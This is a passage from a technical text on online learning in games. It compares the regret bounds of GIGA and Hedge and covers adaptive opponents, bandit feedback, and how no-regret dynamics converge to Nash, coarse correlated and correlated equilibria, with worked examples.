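| GIGA, tuned fixed step, any start | √(2nT) | 245 | 4,472 |
| GIGA, tuned fixed step, uniform start | √((n − 1)T) | 141 | 3,161 |
| Hedge, tuned fixed step, uniform start | √(2T ln n) | 148 | 372 |

With three actions, GIGA's bound is slightly better than Hedge's if both start from the uniform strategy. With four or more, Hedge's bound is better, and with 1,000 it is much better. GIGA's bound of 99,600 is useless because regret can't exceed 2 per round, or 20,000 in total. The bound is this large because the step size doesn't depend on the number of actions.

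*Lecture Notes* (2019), a course text on optimisation for machine learning, compares the growth rates √(nT) for gradient descent and √(T log n) for Hedge, and asks why they differ. Two simple opponents show that the factor of √n is present in GIGA's actual regret, so it is not just the result of a loose proof.

The first opponent shows the harm done by large steps. In one round half of the actions earn 1 and the rest earn −1, and in the next round the signs are reversed, so every fixed action breaks even over each pair of rounds. GIGA starts from the uniform strategy, adds η to the probability of each action that has just won and subtracts η from the others. It loses ηn when the payoffs reverse, and its next step returns it to the uniform strategy. Its regret is therefore ηnT/2, provided η is at most 1/n. With 1,000 actions, 10,000 rounds and the step size tuned for an arbitrary start, the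 regret is 2,236, which is half of the bound. Hedge, with its own tuned step size, loses about 186 to the same opponent. A player with η_t = 1/√t loses a full point in every round after the first, because steps this large move all of the probability onto the half of the actions that has just won.

Small steps do badly against the second opponent, where one action always earns 1 and the others always earn 0. GIGA can raise the probability of the good action by at most η per round, so it needs at least about 1/η rounds to play that action with certainty, and its regret over that time is at least about 1/(2η). The product of this bound and the one from the first opponent is nT/4 for any step size, so at least one of the two regrets is about ½√(nT) or more. No fixed step size therefore removes the factor of √n when there are at least as many rounds as actions.

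Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2026) prove a related lower bound for payoff vectors with only a few non-zero entries in *Block-Norm Geometries for Online Mirror Descent with Sparse Losses*. In their example, one action earns 1 in every round, and s − 1 others, drawn at random each round, also earn 1. With the standard step, the regret of projected gradient ascent is of order √(sT) or more when s is about ln n because, as above, the strategy cannot move more than η per round towards the good action. Hedge updates probabilities by multiplying instead of adding, so a tiny probability can grow to a large one in a number of rounds proportional to ln n.

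Hedge does not always have the smaller bound, however. GIGA's bound depends on the Euclidean length of the payoff vector, and Hedge's depends on the spread between the largest and smallest entries. *Lazy Online Gradient Descent is Universal on Polytopes* (2020) gives regret of order L√T for the gradient method and L√(T log n) for Hedge when the length is at most L. Suppose that in each round one of 1,000 actions earns 1 and the rest earn 0, and that the action earning 1 can change between rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, GIGA's tuned bound from the uniform start is 100, and Hedge's is 186. Games in which most actions do equally well in most rounds favour GIGA.

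Gupta and colleagues interpolate between these extremes by dividing the actions at random into blocks, measuring length in the Euclidean way inside each block, and adding up the results across blocks. One block gives the gradient method, and one block per action gives a close relative of Hedge. In a simulation with 4,096 actions and 250 rounds, an intermediate number of blocks had the lowest regret. They also warn against alternating gradient steps with multiplicative ones. With two actions, they construct a sequence on which the alternating player's regret grows in proportion to T, whatever fixed step sizes it uses, although either method alone would avoid this. A sound way to combine the methods is to run them separately and use a second copy of Hedge to set the weight on each. With payoffs between −1 and 1, they prove that this adds at most 4√(T ln 2) to the regret, or 333 after 10,000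 rounds, which is large for a small game.

### A benchmark that changes over time

Regret against a single fixed action is a weak standard when the opponent changes its habits. Zinkevich also compared the player with a sequence of strategies z_1, …, z_T, one for each round. No method can keep up with an unrestricted sequence, as the first section showed. Most bounds on this kind of regret, called dynamic regret, therefore depend on how much the sequence varies, as *Online Learning with Continuous Variations* (2019) notes. The measure here is the path length

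P = |z_2 − z_1| + … + |z_T − z_{T−1}|.

The proof needs one change. After round t the player is at some distance from z_t, but the next round's inequality uses the distance to z_{t+1}. Swapping one for the other changes the squared distance by at most 2D|z_{t+1} − z_t|, and so adds at most D|z_{t+1} − z_t|/η_t to the bound. With η_t = 1/√t the result is

dynamic regret ≤ D²√T/2 + (√T − 1/2)G² + DP√T,

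which is of the order that Zinkevich proved, √T(1 + P). On the simplex, each switch from one pure action to another adds √2 to P, so it costs at most an extra 2√T. For three actions and 10,000 rounds, a benchmark that switches once raises the bound from 399 to 599, and ten switches raise it to 2,399.

A player who knows P in advance can do better by taking larger steps. With a fixed step, the bound is (D² + 2DP)/(2η) + ηG²T/2, and the best η gives G√(T(D² + 2DP)). The bound is 424 for one switch and 1,122 for ten, growing roughly with the square root of the number of switches. No method can improve on that order. When P is unknown, a player can run many copies of gradient ascent with different step sizes and weight them by their results, as in the ADER algorithm, which Orabona covers.

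Lazy projection can do much worse than a benchmark that changes over time. In the example with 100 rounds of heads and 100 of tails, the greedy learner's dynamic regret against a benchmark that switches once is 6.5, and the lazy learner's is 201. *On the Dynamic Regret of Following the Regularized Leader* (2025) attributes this weakness to the running total, which can grow without limit while the strategy stays at a corner. It proposes pruning, which realigns the total with the strategy when necessary, so the method can stay lazy.

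### Reading a plot of regret

Kwon repeats the practitioner's rule that too small a step makes convergence extremely slow and too large a step prevents it. In a repeated game, these problems appear against different opponents, so testing against only one opponent will miss one of them. The next table gives GIGA's regret in matching pennies after 10,000 rounds, from a uniform start, for three fixed step sizes. The first opponent always plays heads, and the second alternates between heads and tails.

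| Step size | Regret against "always heads" | Regret against alternating play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 0.005 (tuned) | 50.5 | 50 |
| 0.00005 | 5,000.5 | 0.5 |

When the step is too small, the regret curve against the constant opponent starts as a nearly straight line and bends slowly. With the smallest step in the table, it is still rising when the game ends. A plot of the strategy's probabilities shows a slow, smooth drift in the right direction. With the largest step, the curve against the constant opponent is flat after one round, but the curve against the alternating opponent climbs in regular stairs, by half a point per round on average, and never flattens. In that case, the probabilities jump back and forth between (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0).

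On a plot with both axes logarithmic, regret that grows like √T has a slope of one half, and regret that grows in proportion to T has a slope of one. A fixed step tuned for 10,000 rounds can look fine up to that point and then settle at a slope of one, because the loss from overshooting in each round no longer shrinks. A shrinking step fixes this. On an ordinary scale, the same check is to plot regret divided by √T, which should stay below a constant. A curve that falls for a while, even below zero, does not indicate an error.

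The regret curve should use the expected payoff r_t · x_t, not the payoff of the action drawn. In matching pennies, sampling actions adds noise with a standard deviation of up to 100 after 10,000 rounds, which is as large as the bound itself. Regret computed from expected payoffs must stay under the fixed-step bound in every round, whatever the opponent does. If it ever exceeds the bound, either the code has a bug or some payoff vector was longer than the G used to compute the bound.

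## Opponents who react, and payoffs that are only partly seen

The regret bound applies to expected payoffs, treats the opponent's moves as given, and requires the player to see the whole payoff vector after every round. In practice, a player who draws actions at random can earn a payoff above or below the expected one, an opponent may react to the player's earlier moves, and a player may see only the payoff of the action it played.

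### The payoff actually earned

In round t the player draws an action a_t and earns r_t(a_t), but the bound uses the expected payoff r_t · x_t. Let s_t = r_t · x_t − r_t(a_t) be the shortfall due to chance. The realised regret, computed from the payoffs the player earned, is the regret R_T plus s_1 + … + s_T.

Given everything that happened before the draw, s_t is zero on average. Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave Hedge's bound, then limits the average of exp(λs_t) to exp(λ²r_max²/2) for any λ > 0. Applying this one round at a time, from the last round back to the first, limits the average of exp(λ(s_1 + … + s_T)) to exp(λ²T r_max²/2). A positive quantity exceeds a level with probability at most its average divided by that level, so the chance that the total bad luck exceeds c is at most exp(λ²T r_max²/2 − λc). The best choice, λ = c/(T r_max²), makes this exp(−c²/(2T r_max²)). Setting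 it equal to δ and solving for c shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

realised regret ≤ R_T + r_max √(2T ln(1/δ)).

For payoffs between −1 and 1, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 245. The bound for GIGA with three actions, a uniform start and the tuned step was 141, so its realised regret stays below 386, or 0.039 per round, with probability at least 95%.

The argument covers both oblivious and adaptive opponents. An oblivious opponent fixes all its moves in advance, so neither its moves nor GIGA's strategies depend on the draws, and the s_t are independent of one another. An adaptive opponent chooses each move after seeing the player's earlier actions. The s_t are then no longer independent, but each still has mean zero given the past, which is enough for the proof. Bowling notes the same link between expected and realised regret for any "self-oblivious" learner, one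 whose strategy ignores its own past draws. If such a learner's expected regret per round is at most zero in the limit, its realised regret per round is small with high probability.

The proof still relies on the earlier assumption that the opponent moves without seeing a_t. An opponent who saw a_t first would win every round of matching pennies, even against the mixed strategy (0.5, 0.5).

### Tit for tat

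GIGA's regret bound therefore holds against adaptive opponents, but may not mean much against them. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. An opponent playing tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move.

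With the actions in the order (cooperate, defect), the payoff vector is (3, 5) when the opponent cooperates and (0, 1) when it defects. Defection earns more in both cases, so every GIGA update raises the probability of defection until it reaches 1. With Zinkevich's step size this takes one round, because the first update from (0.5, 0.5) adds (5 − 3)/2 = 1 to the probability of defection, which is then capped at 1. With the fixed step of 0.005, tuned for 10,000 rounds, it takes between 100 and 200 rounds, depending on the draws. From then on both players defect, and the learner earns 1 per round.

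Policy regret measures this loss. It is the total payoff that the best constant action would have earned if the player had used it from the start and the opponent had reacted to it, minus the player's own total. The table compares five ways of playing 10,000 rounds against tit for tat.

| Player | Expected total payoff | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
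| Alternate, starting with defection | 25,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| GIGA, fixed step 0.005 | about 10,100 | about 50 | about 19,900 |
| GIGA, step 1/√t | 10,005 | 1 | 19,995 |
| Always defect | 10,004 | 0 | 19,996 |

Regret ranks these players almost exactly backwards. The player who always cooperates has the highest regret because the benchmark gives "always defect" 5 points in every round, although a constant defector would have earned 5 only once against tit for tat. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this benchmark describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the player's real actions while the player secretly plays others. A learner can also keep its regret low by provoking the opponent into making every alternative look bad, as GIGA does here. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines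 whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. The first row of the table shows that it does not against tit for tat.

In *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, Powers and Shoham make the same point with a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5, and add a game in which the opponent is also learning. The learner chooses Up or Down and the opponent Left or Right. Down always earns the learner one point more than Up, so GIGA moves to Down. An opponent who learns its best reply to Down then plays Left, and the learner earns 2. If the learner had kept playing Up, the opponent would have learned to play Right, and the learner would have earned 3. They think ignoring such reactions is reasonable in games with many players, where one player has little influence, but a serious weakness in games with few.

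### Guarantees against opponents who react

No learner can keep policy regret low against every adaptive opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent who reacts only to the learner's first action. Suppose that action is y with probability p. From round 2 onwards, the opponent makes every action lose 1 if the first action was y, and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is about pT, while playing any other action throughout would have lost nothing. Its ordinary regret is zero, because all actions do equally well in every round. Powers and Shoham give a more familiar example, the grim strategy, which cooperates until the learner defects once and then defects forever. To tell a grim opponent from one who always cooperates, the learner has to defect, and by then it is too late to do well against the grim one.

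The situation improves if the opponent forgets. Arora and colleagues consider opponents whose behaviour depends only on the current round and the last m rounds, such as tit for tat, for which m = 1. The learner divides the game into blocks of τ rounds, repeats one action throughout each block, and learns only from the block's average payoff. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent behaves as if the learner had always played that action, so the average shows the action's long-run value. If the underlying method has regret R(J) over J rounds, with losses between 0 and 1, the policy regret is at most

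τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

When R grows like √J, the best block length grows like T^(1/3) and the policy regret like T^(2/3). GIGA can't be the underlying method without changes, because it would need to know how the opponent would have reacted to the action the learner didn't repeat. Arora and colleagues use methods that learn only from the payoffs they receive, such as EXP3, a version of Hedge. Over a million rounds against tit for tat, with blocks of 74 rounds, the EXP3 bound they quote limits the policy regret to about 40,400, or 0.2 points per round after converting to the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above. The learner must earn at least 2.8 points per round on average, so it has to cooperate most of the time.

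Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use a more demanding benchmark called repeated policy regret. It compares the player's payoff with what the player could have earned from strategies that may react to the history of play and may change over time. If both players use tit for tat, this regret stays constant at 2 points, the gain from the best deviation, which is to defect only in the last round. Ordinary regret grows by 2 points per round.

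They prove that three restrictions are necessary, because without any one of them the regret can grow in proportion to T:

- The benchmark strategy must not change too much in total, because no method can keep up with the best sequence of actions.
- The benchmark strategy must not remember everything. Otherwise, a single fixed strategy could contain that whole sequence and use the length of the history to find its place in it.
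- The opponent must not remember everything. In Liu and colleagues' example, the opponent uses round 1 to decide whether it will copy or reverse the learner's first action in round 2, and then repeats its round 2 move forever. It picks the rule that makes permanent defection at least as likely as not, whereas one of the constant actions would have secured permanent cooperation.

The positive results make precise the requirement that the opponent must not remember everything. If two histories agree on their last L rounds, the probability of any action after one may differ from its probability after the other by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), for some constant γ below 1. The learner also needs a subroutine that solves non-convex optimisation problems, which may be computationally intractable. With that subroutine, the regret per round is of order (P/T)^0.2, where P is the total change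 allowed in the benchmark, plus an error that shrinks as the learner takes more past rounds into account.

A cheaper method uses the same projected gradient step as GIGA, applied to strategies that depend on the last m rounds. It controls a weaker quantity, the gain from deviating in one round at a time. In a game with two players and two actions each, and with γ at its largest permitted value of 1/8, its regret per round is of order

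4^(m+1) √(P/T) + (5/8)^(m+1),

apart from factors that are polynomial in m and logarithmic in T. Getting the second term below 0.1 takes m = 4, which makes the factor in front of the first term 1,024.

These conditions are strict. With γ = 1/8 and L = 0, the opponent's probability of playing an action can vary with history by a factor of at most 8/7. An opponent who cooperates half the time after a defection can therefore cooperate at most about 56% of the time after a cooperation, which is a very weak form of tit for tat.

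Liu and colleagues' third method allows stronger reactions but requires the opponents' strategies to change slowly. It needs on the order of Δ/ε⁴ rounds to bring the regret per round down to ε, where Δ is the total change in the opponents' strategies and in the benchmark. Every player, including the learner, must have a bounded memory and give every action some minimum probability. Exact tit for tat fails the minimum probability condition because it never defects after a cooperation, but an opponent who copies the last move 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random satisfies it. In that case, with a memory of one round, the bound contains a factor of 80,000. The learner must also find out after each round what the opponent would have done after every possible history.

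### Learning from one payoff at a time

A player often knows neither the game nor the opponent's move, and sees only the payoff of the action it drew. Researchers call this bandit feedback. GIGA can still run if the player replaces the reward vector r_t with an estimate. The importance-weighted estimate divides the observed payoff by the probability of drawing that action and sets all other entries to zero.

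In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, the strategy was (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the payoff vector was (−1, 0, 1). If the player draws rock, the estimate is (−2, 0, 0); if paper, (0, 0, 0); and if scissors, (0, 0, 5). The average of these estimates, weighted by the probabilities, is the true payoff vector (−1, 0, 1). Rare actions get large estimates when they are drawn, which makes up for the many rounds in which the player learns nothing about them.

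Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2004), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, prove that the gradient-descent bound still holds for expected regret after this substitution, provided the estimate equals the true gradient on average. G must now bound the length of the estimates, which makes the guarantee weaker. In the example, the squared length of the estimate averages 7, compared with 2 for the true payoff vector.

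An estimate can only be right on average if every action has positive probability, and GIGA's projection sets probabilities to zero. Suppose the opponent plays paper until the learner always plays scissors, and then switches to scissors for good. The learner now earns 0 per round, so its estimate is (0, 0, 0) every time and its strategy never changes, although rock would earn 1. Its regret grows by 1 per round. (If every payoff were 2 lower, the estimate would be (0, 0, −2) and the learner would move away from scissors. With estimates, adding a constant to all the payoffs does change the play.)

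The player therefore has to explore. Let it play the GIGA strategy with probability 1 − γ and a uniformly random action with probability γ, where γ now denotes the exploration rate. Every action then has probability at least γ/n. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the squared length of the estimate averages at most n²/γ, and exploring costs at most 2γ per round. With the best step size, the bound on expected regret is

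D n √(T/γ) + 2γT.

The best γ shrinks like T^(−1/3), so the bound grows like T^(2/3). With three actions, 10,000 rounds and a uniform start, γ is about 0.033 and the bound is about 2,000, compared with 141 when the player sees the whole payoff vector.

EXP3 does better by feeding the importance-weighted estimates to Hedge. Hedge's proof weights the square of each estimate by the action's probability, which cancels the division by that probability, whereas GIGA's proof counts the squares in full. The bound quoted by Arora and colleagues, √(7Tn ln n) for losses between 0 and 1, comes to about 960 here after doubling for the wider range of payoffs. The best possible order of regret for n actions is √(nT), and EXP3's bound exceeds this only by a factor of √(ln n).

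These bounds apply to the average over the learner's draws and compare the learner with an action fixed in advance. They cover the best action in hindsight when the opponent is oblivious, because that action doesn't depend on the draws. An adaptive opponent can react to the draws, so the best action can depend on them, and the bounds don't cover it without further argument.

### Estimating a gradient from one cost

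Importance weighting works when the player chooses from a list of actions. In other problems the player chooses a point in a continuous set, such as a weekly advertising budget for each of d channels, and learns only the total cost. Flaxman and colleagues estimate the gradient from that single number. The player picks a random direction u of length 1, plays the point x + δu instead of x, observes the cost c(x + δu), and uses

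(d/δ) c(x + δu) u

as its gradient.

With one channel, u is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The estimate is c(x + δ)/δ or −c(x − δ)/δ, and its average is [c(x + δ) − c(x − δ)]/(2δ), the slope between two points on either side of x. In higher dimensions, the average is the gradient of a smoothed cost, whose value at x is the mean of c over a ball of radius δ around x. The player must keep x far enough inside the feasible set that x + δu never falls outside it.

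A small δ makes the gradient estimates large, with length up to dC/δ if costs lie between −C and C, and a large δ moves the smoothed cost away from the true one. If no cost changes faster than some fixed rate, the best δ shrinks like T^(−1/4) and the expected regret grows like T^(3/4). If the costs are only known to be bounded, the expected regret grows like T^(5/6). For T = 10,000, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and T^(5/6) is about 2,150, compared with 100 for √T.

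Flaxman and colleagues published this result at a conference in 2005. Later methods improve on it, achieving regret of order √T for general convex costs, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can achieve a better order. These methods need more computation, and their bound grows faster with the dimension. The one-point estimate remains the simplest way to run gradient descent without a gradient. Flaxman and colleagues say in their abstract that their guarantee extends to adaptive opponents, but their proofs fix the cost functions in advance, and they say it is unclear whether an argument that handles adaptive opponents for linear costs would work in their setting.

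Bowling avoids long estimates by a different route. The player keeps a running estimate of the payoff vector, and after each round corrects only the entry for the action it played:

new estimate = old estimate + α (observed payoff − old estimate),

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. GIGA then uses the whole estimated vector as if it were r_t. Reinforcement learning commonly uses this kind of update, and its estimates never leave the range of the payoffs and the starting values. Bowling used it only in experiments, and the regret theorem in the same paper assumes that the player sees the true payoff vector.

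Without exploration, a running estimate can stay wrong forever. Suppose action A always pays 0.5, and action B pays 0 until the learner has moved all its probability to A, then 1 in every later round. The learner never plays B again, so its estimate for B stays close to 0, and its regret eventually grows by 0.5 per round. Exploration would eventually reveal the change, but the estimate for a rarely played action would still reflect the rounds when the learner last tried it, not the current round.

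## What several such learners reach on average

GIGA's regret bound holds against any opponent, including another learner. In self-play, where every player uses a learning method, the players' regret bounds together restrict their joint behaviour. In two-player zero-sum games, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. In other games these bounds guarantee less, although GIGA's play satisfies more conditions than its regret bound alone implies.

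### Two players with opposite payoffs

In a two-player zero-sum game, let A be the table of player 1's payoffs, with a row for each of player 1's actions and a column for each of player 2's. When the players use the strategies x_t and y_t in round t, player 1's expected payoff is x_t · Ay_t and player 2's is the negative of that. Let V be player 1's total expected payoff over T rounds, and let x̄ and ȳ be the players' average strategies over those rounds.

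Player 1's payoff vectors Ay_1, …, Ay_T add up to T times Aȳ, so player 1's regret is

R_1 = T × (max over x of x · Aȳ) − V.

In the same way, player 2's regret is

R_2 = V − T × (min over y of x̄ · Ay).

Adding the two removes V:

(R_1 + R_2) / T = (max over x of x · Aȳ) − (min over y of x̄ · Ay).

The right-hand side is the duality gap of the average strategies. Subtracting and adding x̄ · Aȳ shows that the gap is the most player 1 could gain by deviating from x̄ while player 2 plays ȳ, plus the most player 2 could gain by deviating from ȳ while player 1 plays x̄. Neither gain can be negative, so neither player can gain more than the gap, and (x̄, ȳ) is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the gap is zero.

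In rock-paper-scissors with Zinkevich's step size, each player's regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 399. The average strategies therefore form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than 798/10,000, or about 0.08, per round by deviating. With the tuned fixed step size, the regret bound is 245 per player and the most either can gain is 0.049 per round.

Both players need low regret for their average strategies to be close to equilibrium. Suppose two GIGA players play matching pennies with a step size of 0.5. Player 1, who wins when the coins match, starts by playing heads with probability 0.75, and player 2 starts at 0.5. Over four rounds, player 1's probabilities of heads are 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, and player 2's are 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0. Their total regrets are 1.75 and 0.75, so the gap should be (1.75 + 0.75)/4 = 0.625. Their average probabilities of heads are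 0.5 and 0.1875. Player 1 could earn 0.625 per round by always playing tails against player 2's average strategy, even though player 2's own regret is only 0.19 per round.

The equality also proves von Neumann's minimax theorem. Since the gap tends to zero, the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee must equal the lowest payoff to which player 2 can limit player 1. This payoff is the value of the game, and player 1's average payoff lies between the value minus R_1/T and the value plus R_2/T.

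*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extends the equality to zero-sum polymatrix games. In these games, each player plays a two-player game with each of its neighbours in a network, using the same strategy in all of them, and the payoffs of all players always add up to zero. The equality does not extend to every three-player zero-sum game, because any two-player game becomes one if we add a third player who makes no decisions and receives the negative of the other two players' combined payoff.

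### Keeping and reporting the average

The program only needs a running mean to compute the average, and after round T it moves this mean 1/T of the way towards x_T. The equality weights every round equally, so the average should too, even when the step size shrinks. The average includes x_1 but not x_{T+1}, which the player has computed but not yet used.

The players may discard early rounds if they both discard the same ones, because the regret proof can start from any round. With Zinkevich's step size, the regret bound for the last 5,000 of 10,000 rounds is about 188 per player. The average over those rounds therefore has a gap of at most about 0.075, slightly below the bound of 0.08 for the whole run.

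A simulation can give each player its expected payoffs against the other's mixed strategy. If each player instead sees only the moves the other draws, the equality still holds exactly, provided the averages are the frequencies of the moves and the regrets are the realised ones. In the last section, the realised regret of a player with three actions and a uniform start stayed below 386 with probability at least 95%. Both players' regrets therefore stay below this limit with probability at least 90%, and the gap is then at most 0.077.

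The number to report is the duality gap of the average strategies, which is the largest entry of Aȳ minus the smallest entry of x̄A and takes one pass through the payoff table to compute. It should equal (R_1 + R_2)/T up to rounding, so comparing the two tests the code. If they differ, the averages may cover different rounds, or one player's payoffs may have the wrong sign. A test on rock-paper-scissors should avoid starting both players at the uniform strategy, because that is already the equilibrium and, with expected payoffs, neither player would ever move.

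Some authors halve the gap and call the result exploitability, so a published figure should come with its definition. It should also be labelled as describing the average strategies, because the current strategies can cycle around the equilibrium without approaching it.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

In most games the players' payoffs do not sum to zero, and the average strategies can be misleading. Suppose two players each earn 1 when they choose the same letter, A or B, and 0 otherwise. If they both choose A in half of the rounds and both choose B in the rest, they always match. Each player's average strategy is (0.5, 0.5), but two players who drew independently from those averages would match only half of the time.

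The record of joint play keeps this information. A program can sample from it by picking one of the T rounds at random and having every player draw an action from the strategy it used in that round. For two players, a program can store the record as a table whose entry for actions a and b is the average of x_t(a) y_t(b) over the rounds. With many players the table becomes too large, so it is easier to store the strategies from each round.

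*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes such equilibria with a mediator, who draws a joint action from a known distribution and privately recommends to each player its part of that action. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would do better on average by committing to one fixed action before seeing its recommendation.

A short proof shows that no-regret players approach this set. Under the record, player i's average payoff is the mean of r_t · x_t over the rounds. If player i always played action a while the others kept to the record, its average payoff would be the mean of r_t(a). By the definition of regret, the largest gain from such a switch is R_i/T. The record is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error equal to the largest R_i/T among the players. With three actions each, payoffs between −1 and 1 and Zinkevich's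 step size, this error is at most 0.04 after 10,000 rounds, however many players there are.

*A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023) shows that in two-player zero-sum games, the players' separate strategies in a coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium. If the coarse correlated equilibrium is approximate, with error ε, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium with error at most 2ε.

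In other games, a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives an example based on a game of matching letters. Each player can choose A, B, or a copy of either, A⁻ or B⁻, which has the same effect but carries a penalty. Suppose a match earns 1, a mismatch earns 0 and the penalty is 0.4. Each copy then earns 0.4 less than its original whatever the other player does, so it is strictly dominated. If the players choose (A⁻, A⁻) in half of the rounds and (B⁻, B⁻) in the rest, each earns 0.6 per round. A player who always chose A, or always chose B, would match only half of the time and earn 0.5. Neither player therefore has any regret, although both play a strictly dominated action in every round.

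The regret benchmark is weak here because a player who switches to a fixed action gives up coordination with the others. Each player would lose at least 0.1 by switching, so the record is a strong coarse correlated equilibrium in the sense of *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2022). *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that, in some congestion games, specially chosen no-regret algorithms approach such an equilibrium at a rate of 1/T while every player uses strictly dominated strategies in every round.

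### Correlated equilibrium

In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by changing its action after seeing the recommendation. The penalised copies fail this test because a player told to play A⁻ earns 0.4 more by playing A.

Hartline distinguishes the three kinds of equilibrium using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player loses 6 in a tie. The next table compares what a player earns by following the recommendations, by always playing the best fixed action, and by choosing the best reply to each recommendation.

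| Distribution of joint play | Following | Best fixed action | Best reply to each recommendation | Kind of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players mix uniformly and independently | −2 | −2 | −2 | Nash |
| The six pairs without a tie, equally likely | 0 | −2 | 0 | Correlated |
| (scissors, paper) and (paper, scissors), equally likely | 0 | 0 | 1 | Coarse correlated |

Under the last distribution, a player told to play paper knows that the other will play scissors, so it should switch to rock. But always playing rock gains nothing, because the player would then lose the rounds it now wins with scissors.

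A player who wants to rule out such gains needs low swap regret, which compares its play with the best rule of the form "whenever you would have played a, play f(a) instead". Hartline proves that the record is a correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has swap regret, and describes how to get low swap regret from ordinary no-regret methods. The player runs one copy of the method for each of its n actions. In each round it finds a strategy x such that picking copy a with probability x(a) and then following that copy's strategy gives x again. It plays x and gives copy a the payoff vector multiplied by x(a). Because copy a has low regret on these scaled payoffs, replacing a with any other action would gain the player little.

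If each of the n copies runs GIGA with a fixed step size η, adding up their regret bounds gives a swap regret of at most nD²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. The best η makes this bound DG√(nT). With three actions, payoffs between −1 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 424, compared with 245 for ordinary regret. The player also has to run all n copies and solve a system of linear equations in every round.

### Proximal regret

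A single copy of GIGA does not reach a correlated equilibrium in general, but it does have low regret against many rules whose output depends on its strategy. If a rule φ maps each strategy to a strategy, the regret against φ is the sum over rounds of r_t · (φ(x_t) − x_t), which is what the player would have gained by playing φ(x_t) instead of x_t in every round. Ordinary regret covers only constant rules, where φ(x) is the same for every x.

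Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria*, study rules built from a function f on the set of strategies. The proximal rule for f sends x to the point p that minimises

f(p) + ½ |p − x|²,

so it trades a low value of f against staying close to x. The function f need not be convex and may be infinite in places, as long as the minimum exists. If f is zero at one point z and infinite elsewhere, the rule always gives z, and proximal regret becomes ordinary regret. If f is zero on some closed set of strategies and infinite elsewhere, the rule picks the nearest point of that set.

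In the proof for ordinary regret, the distance to a fixed z can only fall so far. Proximal rules have a benchmark that moves with the player, so the distance to it does not cancel from one round to the next. Cai and colleagues replace half the squared distance by the minimum value itself, M(x), known as the Moreau envelope. Let p_t be the proximal point for x_t. Since p_t is one of the candidates in the minimum that defines M(x_{t+1}), and projection does not increase distances to points of the simplex,

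M(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(p_t) + ½ |x_t + η_t r_t − p_t|² = M(x_t) − η_t r_t · (p_t − x_t) + η_t² |r_t|² / 2.

Rearranging gives

r_t · (p_t − x_t) ≤ (M(x_t) − M(x_{t+1})) / η_t + η_t |r_t|² / 2.

This has the same form as the one-round inequality in the proof of the regret bound. M varies by at most D²/2 over the simplex, so summing over the rounds gives the same bounds as before. In the three-action example, unmodified GIGA has regret of at most 399 against every proximal rule after 10,000 rounds.

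### Exchanging two probabilities

One rule exchanges the probabilities of two actions a and b. In the rock-paper-scissors example from the second section, the strategy was (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the payoff vector was (−1, 0, 1), so the player earned −0.3. Exchanging rock and scissors gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which earns 0.3, so the regret against this rule in that round is 0.6.

GIGA keeps this regret low because the payoffs that make the exchange profitable also push the two probabilities together. Let d = x(a) − x(b). The exchange gains −d × (r(a) − r(b)), and a step without projection changes d by η(r(a) − r(b)). Each such step therefore reduces d²/2 by η times the gain, apart from a term of order η². Since d²/2 stays between 0 and ½, the total gain can keep growing only through the order η² terms.

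The exchange is a symmetric linear rule, meaning that it has the form φ(x) = Px + q for some vector q and some matrix P that equals its transpose. The exchange is not proximal, but the rule that moves halfway towards it is, because it gives the nearest strategy in which the two actions have equal probability. The regret against the full exchange is twice the regret against the halfway rule, so it is at most 490 in the three-action example with the tuned fixed step. Cai and colleagues use the same argument for every symmetric linear rule that maps the set of strategies into itself.

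These rules are enough to exclude the bad records above. In the game with penalised copies, exchanging A and A⁻ would gain 0.2 per round on average. In rock-paper-scissors with costly ties, exchanging paper and rock would gain 1 per round under the coarse correlated equilibrium in the table. GIGA players cannot approach either record, because their regret per round against an exchange tends to zero.

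Ahunbay and Bichler (2025), in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, work out what symmetric linear rules imply for games with finitely many actions. They call a distribution from which no such rule gains a semicoarse correlated equilibrium. Two families of rules are enough to test for it:

- Choose a set of actions S. Replace every action in S by a uniformly random action outside S, and leave the others alone.
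- Arrange some of the actions in a cycle. Replace each of them by one of its two neighbours, with probability ½ each. With two actions in the cycle, this is the exchange.

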